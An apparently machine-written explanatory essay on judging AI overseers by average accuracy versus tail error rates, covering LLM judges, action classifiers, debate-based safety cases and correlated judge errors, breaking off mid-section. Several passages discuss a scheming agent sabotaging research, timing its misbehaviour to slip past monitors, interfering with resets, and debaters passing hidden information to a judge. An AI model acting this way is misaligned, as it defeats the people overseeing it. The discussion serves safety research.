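# Average accuracy versus tail error rates as standards for AI oversight

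## What an AI overseer is and how its errors are counted

An AI overseer is a person, an AI model, or a combination of the two that judges what an AI system writes or does. It may label an answer right or wrong, rank several answers, or approve or block an action before it takes effect. Overseers make mistakes, so anyone who plans to rely on one must first decide whether it is good enough, usually by measuring how often its verdicts are correct. This measure is an average over all cases, so an overseer can score well on it and still fail on the few cases where a mistake does the most harm.

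*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two points at which developers use oversight. During training, the model learns from the overseer's verdicts. At deployment, an overseer, often a person, decides whether to accept a particular answer. An isolated wrong verdict in training is only one label among many, but the model will learn any mistake the overseer makes consistently. At deployment, a single wrong approval may be enough to cause an accident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that overseers audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

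Much of the research is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Errors are harder to count under the later definition because it is unclear who could supply the correct answers.

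### Models, people and combinations as overseers

Suppose two chatbots answer the same question about a medicine, and a third model reads both answers and picks the better one. The third model is an LLM judge, a large language model acting as an overseer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes this pairwise comparison from direct assessment, in which the judge scores a single answer on its own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions listwise judging, and notes that pairwise judging is used both to evaluate models and to train them on AI feedback.

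An overseer can also check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that checks the riskier commands before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorize. A human can oversee the same agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops and asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network.

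Overseers are also commonly combined. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The errors of such a system differ from those of any single layer. For example, if a later layer receives only the cases that an earlier layer flagged, it can correct false alarms but cannot recover anything the earlier layer missed. Evaluators should therefore score the whole combination as it will run.

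### Ground truth and the four counts

Scoring a verdict means comparing it with the ground truth, the label that counts as correct for a given case. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) label a response 1 if humans judge it correct and 0 if they do not, assuming that the humans agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) get most of their labels by construction. They start from quiz questions with known answers and have a language model write a correct explanation, then a second version with a planted error, so they know in advance which answer in each pair is better.

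Both methods can mislead, because people mislabel cases and planted errors may not resemble the errors that AI systems make unprompted. Labelling mistakes barely change an average, but they can ruin a count of rare events. If 10 of 10,000 cases are truly bad and labellers are wrong 2% of the time, they will mark about 200 good cases as bad, and about 95% of the cases marked bad will actually be good.

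When every case has a label and the overseer either passes or rejects it, each verdict falls into one of four cells. The invented figures below describe an overseer that has ruled on 10,000 actions by a coding agent.

| | Bad actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer rejects | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Overseer passes | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The *miss rate* is the share of bad cases that the overseer passes, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good cases that it rejects, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. *Average accuracy* is the share of all cases on which the verdict matches the ground truth, here 80 plus 9,702 out of 10,000, or 97.82%. The miss rate and the false alarm rate have different denominators, so a false alarm rate of only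 2% still yields 198 wrongly rejected cases, more than twice as many as the 80 bad cases that the overseer stopped. A person who has to look into every rejection will spend most of their time on harmless ones.

Publications use different names for these rates. Anthropic reports the miss rate as a false-negative rate, meaning the fraction of dangerous actions that get through, and the false alarm rate as a false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of benign actions that the classifier blocks. Google's machine learning course uses *recall* for one minus the miss rate, if the bad case is the one to be detected. But Lee and colleagues treat a correct response as the positive case, so their *sensitivity* is one minus the false alarm rate and their *specificity* is one minus the miss rate. This is the reverse of medical usage, where the positive case is the sick patient. Anyone who compares figures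 across papers has to check which class the authors call positive.

Pairwise judging has a single error rate, so it does not fit the table. One of the two answers is always worse, and the judge either prefers it or does not, which leaves no separate miss rate. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so an LLM judge that is right on 60% of pairs is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

All of these rates can also be calculated for a *slice* of the test set, which is a subset of cases that share a stated property, such as topic, type of error or level of severity. Li and colleagues define a judge's accuracy on a slice as the average over the items in it. Suppose 10 of the 100 bad actions in the table were deletions of shared data and the overseer passed 5 of them. Its miss rate on that slice would be 50%, compared with 20% overall.

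### How the base rate enters into accuracy

Average accuracy is tied to the other three figures by an identity. Out of *N* cases, the number of good ones is *N* × (1 − base rate), and the overseer rightly passes a fraction (1 − false alarm rate) of them. The number of bad ones is *N* × base rate, and it rightly rejects a fraction (1 − miss rate). Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

accuracy = (1 − base rate)(1 − false alarm rate) + base rate × (1 − miss rate).

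For the overseer in the table, this comes to 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.9782, as before. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive the same equation with disease prevalence as the base rate and credit it to earlier work by Alberg and colleagues.

Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on good cases and performance on bad ones, and the base rate sets the weights. When bad cases are rare, performance on them has little effect on accuracy. If the overseer in the table caught every bad action, its accuracy would rise from 97.82% to 98.02%. If it instead halved its false alarms and still missed one bad action in five, its accuracy would rise to 98.81%. A developer who tuned it for accuracy alone would choose the second improvement.

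The weights also depend on who put the test set together. Grunau and Linn point out that researchers fix the proportion of sick people in a study themselves, often for reasons of budget or convenience, and that the resulting accuracy need not carry over to a population with a different proportion. The same goes for overseers. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad actions, the overseer in the table would score 89%, with no change in its behavior. In general, when the miss rate is higher than the false alarm rate, accuracy falls as the base rate rises. (This supposes that the two rates themselves stay put, which they will not do if the bad actions in use are subtler than the bad actions in the test.)

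Suppose one case in a thousand is bad. An overseer that approves everything provides no oversight, but it is 99.9% accurate (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0) because it raises no false alarms, even though it misses every bad case. An overseer that catches nine in ten bad cases and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones is less accurate, at about 99.0% (0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.90). To match the first overseer's accuracy, it would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100 good cases.

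The miss rate alone is not an adequate replacement for accuracy, because an overseer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is unusable. Most overseers fall between approving everything and blocking everything, and their designers can usually adjust how strict they are. A stricter threshold for approval lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

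The share of outputs an overseer approves is easy to confuse with its accuracy. People who use an LLM judge to evaluate another model often report this share as the model's score. Lee and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A judge that marks every response correct gives every model 100%. A judge with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. At exactly 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the reported score is right on average, but 15% of the individual verdicts are still wrong. A judge can therefore be adequate for estimating an overall score but poor at catching individual bad outputs.

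### Hard cases and high-stakes cases

None of the figures so far reflects how much an error matters or how difficult it was to avoid. A *hard case* is one that an overseer is likely to get wrong. A *high-stakes case* is one in which a wrong verdict would cause serious harm, whether or not the case is hard.

Some of the answer pairs that Li and colleagues built are hard to judge but not high-stakes. For example, both answers might be short explanations of a physics question from a college exam, and the flawed one may differ only in leaving out a necessary qualification. A second check scores how subtle the planted error is, and the model rewrites the answer up to three times if the error is too obvious. A judge can easily choose the flawed explanation, but the only effect is a slight change in a benchmark score. The stakes depend on how an answer is used, so the same omission in advice to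 a patient could do real harm.

A case can also be high-stakes and easy. An agent might try to run a migration, a change to a database's structure, on a company's live database, as in one of the past incidents Anthropic lists. Suppose the user had asked only for a spelling correction on a help page. Anyone who reads the command can see that it isn't part of the task, but approving it might take down a service that thousands of people depend on. How hard a case is depends on the overseer, although the harm from an error does not. Anthropic also describes users who have clicked "approve" so often that they no longer look closely, and this case would be hard for them.

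The *tail error rate* is an overseer's error rate on the hardest cases or on the highest-stakes cases. These groups need not overlap, so a tail error rate is informative only if readers know which group it covers. One overseer might do badly on subtle quiz questions but never approve a destructive command, while another might do well on the questions but approve some destructive commands, and both could have the same average accuracy.

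Average accuracy is a single number that draws on every case in the test, and it may be enough for deciding whether to accept an overseer when each error does little harm. The miss rate on high-stakes cases is closer to what people fear from a bad overseer, but it rests on far fewer cases, and someone has to decide beforehand which cases count as high-stakes.

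## Deciding whether an average is enough

Anyone choosing a measure for an overseer should first work out how much harm one wrong verdict can do, and how many wrong verdicts can go through before someone notices and corrects the cause. If both are small, the total harm depends on how often the overseer errs and hardly at all on which cases it gets wrong, so average accuracy is a reasonable measure.

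### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this condition a mathematical form. An AI system makes a series of decisions, and its developers keep retraining it on the decisions it has already faced. The most value a single decision can lose is ρ (rho), the difference in value between the best and worst choices available at that point, assuming the system decides well afterward. Retraining happens after a delay of *k* decisions. The system can therefore do roughly ρ*k* of damage before retraining can correct it, and Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake.

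The goal is a total utility within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned system, one that acts as its developers intend, would have achieved. Here ρ is the most a bad decision can cost, *k* is the retraining lag in decisions, *T* is the number of decisions, and O means "up to a constant factor". The total shortfall can grow only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. If a bad decision costs at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the formula without its constant allows a shortfall of $10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million over the first million decisions, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it allows $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If a bad decision could cost $10 million, meeting the goal would protect nobody, because the formula would allow a shortfall of $1 trillion over the first million decisions.

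An average is a reasonable target here because the total loss is the average loss multiplied by *T*, and no small group of decisions contributes enough to need separate attention. Developers also do not have to foresee every difficult case. When users bring a new kind of task, the system may handle it badly until the developers retrain it on the new cases, but the damage in the meantime is limited. This assumes that the system cannot corrupt its own training or seize resources faster than the developers can retrain it.

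The square-root guarantee comes from online learning theory, where it was proved for convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss functions. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, so Christiano's argument for applying the guarantee to them is heuristic. Low-stakes settings can also still be harmful, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes if the people in charge cannot understand any of them. The bound also assumes that the training signal is correct.

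### The debate safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when the signal is only mostly right. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

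Since people would struggle to judge such work directly, the overseer is a debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner, and the developers reward the debaters accordingly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters who play this way give wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
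3. The developers go on debating the agent's answers and actions during use and retrain it every *k* steps, so the error rate never drifts above a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. Successful sabotage would take at least *Z* individually bad actions, and an agent with an error rate of ε is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support this argument. For step 1, they do not know how to rule out that a model deliberately avoids certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them. Step 2 relies on a debate protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), whose guarantee holds on average, and there is no proof that the judge can tell which debater is right on every question. An average guarantee is enough for ε′, but it leaves open how large ε′ will be.

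A model can be wrong much more often than the judge used to train it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* for the case where the judge's wrong verdicts are arbitrary. They construct learning problems in which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes on the order of *d* mistakes for each wrong verdict. With *d* at 20, and again leaving out the constant, a judge who is wrong in 0.1% of debates could leave the model wrong 2% of the time. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, expect random judging errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. The problems in the proof are worst cases and may be rare in practice, but they show that ε′ can't be inferred from the judge's accuracy alone.

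The experiments are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate training prevented the collapse in judge accuracy that occurred under ordinary training on AI feedback. It is not yet known whether the benefit carries over to questions without a checkable answer, which are the ones for which developers most need debate.

Buhl and colleagues also give a continuous version of the argument, for harm that builds up gradually instead of arriving at the *Z*th bad action. The total shortfall is then O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). The first term, from Christiano, is the loss from adapting to new cases. The second is the loss from ε′*T* lasting errors, up to ρ each. It grows in proportion to *T*, so it eventually dominates. If *k* is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and after 100 million the second is ten times the first. The average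 loss per decision therefore levels off at about ρε′ instead of shrinking to zero. If ρ is $10 and ε′ is still 1%, that is 10 cents per decision, which a prospective user can compare with what each decision is worth.

Both versions assume that every error does as much harm as possible. Buhl and colleagues explain that they have no good way to tell where the judging fails or what the resulting errors would do. The agent might be scheming, and might do harm in exactly those cases where the judge cannot catch it, so they treat it as the most competent adversary that its error rate allows. This assumption allows a safety argument to rely on an average, because nobody needs to know where the errors fall if the worst place for them is still tolerable. However, the developers have to show that no action open to the agent, however cleverly chosen, does much damage by itself.

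### Ten bad actions in a thousand

Buhl and colleagues leave the numbers open. Suppose that a run consists of 1,000 actions, that ε is 0.1% and that sabotage takes ten bad actions, so *Z* = 10. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of ten or more is

P(*X* ≥ 10) = Σ C(1000, *i*) × 0.001^*i* × 0.999^(1000 − *i*), summed from *i* = 10 to 1,000,

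which comes to about one in ten million. At two runs a day, the chance of sabotage within a year would still be less than one in 10,000. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, however.

| Assumptions | Probability of reaching *Z* |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, ε = 0.1%, *Z* = 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| The same, but *Z* = 5 | 1 in 275 |
| The same, but ε = 1% | 54% |
| Error rate of 5% in one run out of 100 and about 0.05% in the others | 1 in 100 per run |
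| Ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the others | 1 in 10 per run |
| Independent errors that accumulate over ten runs | 54% after ten runs |

Both *Z* and ε are hard to estimate. Developers would have to estimate *Z* by imagining how an attack might go, and Buhl and colleagues note that the agent may become more capable through online training and then need fewer steps. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1% takes many test cases because such errors are rare.

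In the fourth row, the average error rate is still 0.1%, but the errors cluster. Perhaps the judge consistently misunderstands one research topic in a hundred. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the debate safety case, gives reasons to expect such clusters. Copies of an agent share weights, training data and training methods, and human reviewers share biases. Ten papers that each seem to show that a new model is safe may all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

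The fifth row describes an agent that chooses when to misbehave. It behaves perfectly for nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth, so its average is again 0.1%. No pattern of errors with that average can do worse, because by Markov's inequality the probability of ten or more errors in a run is at most the expected number divided by ten. The average therefore guarantees only that sabotage succeeds in at most one run in ten. Assuming that errors are independent lowers that figure by a factor of nearly a million. But this assumption fits poorly with the pessimism described above, since an adversary able to make every error contribute to sabotage is unlikely to leave the timing to chance. A limit on errors that held within every run would exclude this behaviour, which a limit on the average over many runs allows.

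Even if errors are independent, the calculation fails when they accumulate, because after ten runs the expected number of bad actions is ten. The resets are meant to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues concede that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that successive copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. They also mention sabotage through statements that are subtly misleading but not false, spread over a long period. The papers themselves leave the data centre, and a false result in one can become the starting point of the next.

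*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a further difficulty with ε, which is that an error rate always refers to some distribution of questions. Human judges might be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions people normally ask them, but trained debaters will ask different questions, and most of these could fall within that 0.1%. The judge's measured accuracy would then be correct for ordinary questions but irrelevant to the debate. The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions, so that the claim survives only if the argument for it can withstand that many errors. Someone must still choose the distribution and set ε. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to check a sample of answers with larger teams of experts. Another is to raise ε until the method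 stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which would base ε on what keeps the method useful rather than on what is safe.

### How many deployments are low-stakes?

The case for relying on average accuracy depends partly on developers being able to lower the stakes. They can cut an agent's network access, restrict its permissions, reset its environment and hold back irreversible actions. Buhl and colleagues think that early systems with roughly human-level abilities could do important safety research under these conditions, and that this research might help with the more dangerous systems that follow.

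Much of the current use of agents also looks fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. A language model classified each call separately, so the results don't show the combined effect of a series of harmless-looking calls. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to grow as agents spread to other fields. It also warns that its averages can hide the riskiest deployments. The figures suggest that many users can rely on an average, but a particular user can't tell from them whether an average is enough for their own case.

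However, Buhl and colleagues write that the low-stakes claim probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If a single bad action is enough, *Z* is 1, and an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of taking at least one bad action in 1,000. Retraining afterwards would be too late, so they suggest generating many candidate actions and applying the debate and retraining to those before the agent carries any out. They think this may repair step 3 of their argument, but only part of step 4.

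Counting errors also leaves out any harm that comes with correct verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can win honestly while choosing winning arguments that convey something extra to the judge. The amount conveyed per round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and a limit on ε′ does not restrict it.

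When the stakes are high, one alternative to averaging over cases is to limit the probability of accepting each false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contains a protocol that does this, whatever strategy the model uses to defend the claim. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of 100 requirements. If the schedule violates any of them, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the violation. After about 300 independent random checks, all done correctly, a bad schedule has less than a 5% chance of being accepted, even if an adversary designed it. (With only 100 requirements, the organizer would do better to check them all.) To use this approach, someone has to prove, for each kind of task, how likely a check is to expose a false claim, and also has to limit how often people carry out the check wrongly. Such a proof is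 possible for a schedule, but nobody knows how to give one for a research paper on AI safety.

### Are severe errors rarer?

An average would be safer to use if overseers rarely missed the worst errors. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that people may miss severe mistakes less often than minor ones, so that the mistakes they do miss are inconsequential. This is somewhat plausible, since a deleted database is easier to notice than a misplaced comma. But Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in the idea, and they don't use it in their main argument.

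*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 real bugs in software projects. All four setups found high-severity bugs more often than low- or medium-severity ones, but their overall miss rates ran from 67% to 82%. A reviewer could be better at finding severe bugs and still miss many of them. The severity labels also came from a language model, which assigned them from descriptions of the bugs and their fixes.

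*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested the idea more directly. The study took correct records of AI agents working with patients' health data, inserted one error into each of 416 copies, and asked six LLM judges to assess the originals and the copies. Each judge's score was how much more often it flagged the faulty copies than the originals, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. Judges scored 16 percentage points higher on errors that could kill or permanently injure a patient than on other errors.

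However, only 12 errors were that severe, and nine of them were tenfold overdoses. Judges are good at spotting wrong doses of any kind, so the gap may reflect the type of error rather than its severity. The study also included nine doses that were ten times too low, which its rules counted as less severe. Ghafouri's figures imply that the six judges together missed four out of 54 overdoses and four out of 54 underdoses. The judges therefore did no better on the severe cases when the type of error was the same, although the numbers are far too small to be conclusive. One judge, a model tuned for medicine, accounted for all four missed overdoses. The errors that could injure a patient and that most judges missed were all values that the agent had misreported from the record.

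Even an overseer that does tend to miss severe actions less often than minor ones may not be good enough. Suppose two kinds of bad action are equally common, one costing $1,000 and the other $1 million, and the overseer misses 10% of the cheap ones and 1% of the expensive ones. The expensive misses are ten times rarer, but they account for 99% of the expected loss. For the remaining errors to be inconsequential, the miss rate has to fall faster than the harm rises.

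A proper test would compare errors of the same type and subtlety that differ only in the harm they would do. People who have not seen the overseers' verdicts would rate the severity, and the overseers would include humans working under realistic time pressure, since the hypothesis is about human error. The errors should also come from a system that is trying to get past the overseer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, and nothing in that process makes those mistakes more likely to be trivial. They propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a body of research, a second team looks for them with AI assistance, and the researchers record the type and severity of every error that gets through. If severe errors are rare among accidental mistakes but common among hidden ones, the hypothesis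 would hold only for careless systems, not scheming ones.

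## How a high average hides concentrated failures

An overseer that catches careless mistakes but misses deliberately hidden ones has a concentrated failure, meaning that its errors fall mostly in one type of case. Its average accuracy can still be high, and can stay high as the failure gets worse.

### Small slices carry little weight

If every case belongs to exactly one slice, average accuracy is the sum of the slice accuracies, each multiplied by the slice's share of all cases:

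accuracy = Σ (share of slice *i*) × (accuracy on slice *i*).

Suppose an overseer is right on 99.5% of ordinary cases, which make up 97% of the total, and on 50% of the remaining 3%, which is no better than chance. Its average accuracy is 0.97 × 0.995 + 0.03 × 0.50, or 98.0%. In 10,000 cases it makes about 199 mistakes, and 150 of them fall among the 300 cases that aren't ordinary. If the mistakes were spread evenly across all cases, about six would fall among those 300.

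If the developers then raise accuracy on ordinary cases to 99.9%, the average rises to 98.4%, but the overseer is still right only half the time on the other 3%, which now account for 94% of its mistakes. Raising accuracy on that 3% from 50% to about 63% would have improved the average by the same amount. The developers can't tell from the average which improvement is better, and ordinary cases are usually easier to collect and learn from.

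The share of each type of action can also change. A coding agent that mostly edits text files may later take on more database work, which could grow from 3% of its actions to 30%.

| Overseer | Average if the bad slice is 3% of cases | Average if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% on ordinary cases, 50% on the slice | 98.0% | 84.7% |
| 99.9% on ordinary cases, 50% on the slice | 98.4% | 84.9% |
| 97% on all cases | 97.0% | 97.0% |

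The overseer in the last row looks like the worst of the three in the first column and is by far the best in the second. It overtakes the overseer in the first row once the slice exceeds about 5% of cases. (The effect of the base rate on accuracy is the special case in which the two slices are the good cases and the bad ones.)

Average accuracy limits the error rate on any slice of cases, but the limit is weak for small slices. A slice's error rate can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the slice's share of all cases. At 98% accuracy, a slice with 10% of the cases has an error rate of at most 20%, but the overseer could be wrong on every case in a slice with 2% or less.

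This calculation is possible only if someone has identified the slice, and often nobody has. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unlabelled subsets that affect how well a model performs. One of their examples is a model trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax had one.

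The radiologist then labelled the drains, and the researchers calculated the model's AUC separately for patients with and without one. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it. Guessing yields 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The model had apparently learned in part to recognize the treatment. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

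A hip fracture model in the same study missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and, by these figures, nearly a third of the misses. However, models can do well on small subsets, and poor performance on a subset is not always dangerous. On limb X-rays, a third model did best on images showing metal hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal images, and worst on those showing degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this disease was unlikely to matter clinically. These models are long out of date, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes medical imaging systems that perform well on average and fail on subsets that developers can't identify from the information they have.

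### Judges that fail on the same cases

Taking a majority vote among several overseers removes nearly all of their independent errors but none of the errors they all share. If nine overseers each err on 10% of cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only about 0.09% of cases. But suppose half of each overseer's errors come from a blind spot that all nine share, covering 5% of cases, and the other half are independent. Each overseer is still 90% accurate, yet the majority is now wrong on about 5% of cases. Voting also makes the shared errors look more trustworthy, because the overseers are unanimous on those cases.

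Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

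Newer models seem no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective panel size. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent judges. The panel therefore carries as much information as

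*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The main panel of Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two different prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the effective size above 1/ρ, which is just under five. The three frontier judges were worth 1.4. In the invented panel of nine the correlation is 0.47, so the panel is worth 1.9 judges.

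*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a result close to that invented case, but with real models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%), whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on a second task with fixed labels, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth a similar 2.0 judges and was less accurate than its best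 member (92.7% against 95.5%).

Panels can still be worth having, though it is a mistake to treat nine votes as nine independent pieces of evidence. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that outperformed every individual judge, even though it was worth only 2.6 independent votes. Finding the best judge also requires labelled cases, and a panel gives some protection against choosing a poor one.

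The effective size is not a reliable safety measure either, because ρ is itself an average. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure confined to judges that tend to favor an answer for its position on the page. They reversed the correct labels on pairs where these judges already leaned towards the answer that the reversal would make wrong. When at least three quarters of the judges agreed, their verdict was right 89.7% of the time with 5% of labels reversed and 79.1% of the time with 20% reversed. Meanwhile the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel looked more independent as its verdicts got worse. The unaltered data also contained such subgroups, and dropping one cluster of similar judges corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts.

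AI judges of different designs can share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Jev scored essays, dialogues and other texts against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three ordinary LLM judges had given the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of this type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

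This undermines the common practice of having a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a better one. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, such combinations with the three LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Majority votes brought no significant gain. However, some of the confident errors may not be errors. On items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those cases.

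Judges might also fail together because some cases are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical method that gives each question its own difficulty, and much of the correlation disappeared. But the method infers difficulty from the same answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a common flaw in training will count as hard. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked unrelated, and the correlation reappeared once they included models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't be used to determine which explanation is right. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or somewhat more with finer categories.

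The dispute makes little difference to whether someone should accept a panel, because the panel passes the same bad cases either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy: a judge with different training may help if the judges share a flaw, but a hard case calls for a more capable judge or better evidence, such as the result of running the code.

Overlapping errors are most damaging when an overseer shares them with the system it supervises. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes/no questions and passes another model's answer whenever it matches its own. The judge and the model are each wrong on 100 questions.

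| Overlap between the two sets of errors | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Average accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected by chance | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Complete | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The judge's verdict is wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong, so its average accuracy is 90% in every row. If its errors overlap completely with those of the model it is judging, it approves every answer. In a milder version of this, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. In the study by Goel and colleagues, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges in that study favored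 models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### When the supervised system selects the cases

Training can make an overseer's rare errors common. A system that learns from an overseer's verdicts will move towards whatever the overseer rates highly, including anything the overseer overrates. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves when this can and can't happen. The overseer in the paper is a reward model, which learns from training data to score actions. A second system then learns to choose the actions with the highest scores. Its regret is the share of the achievable value that it loses, from 0 for the best possible behavior to 1 for the worst.

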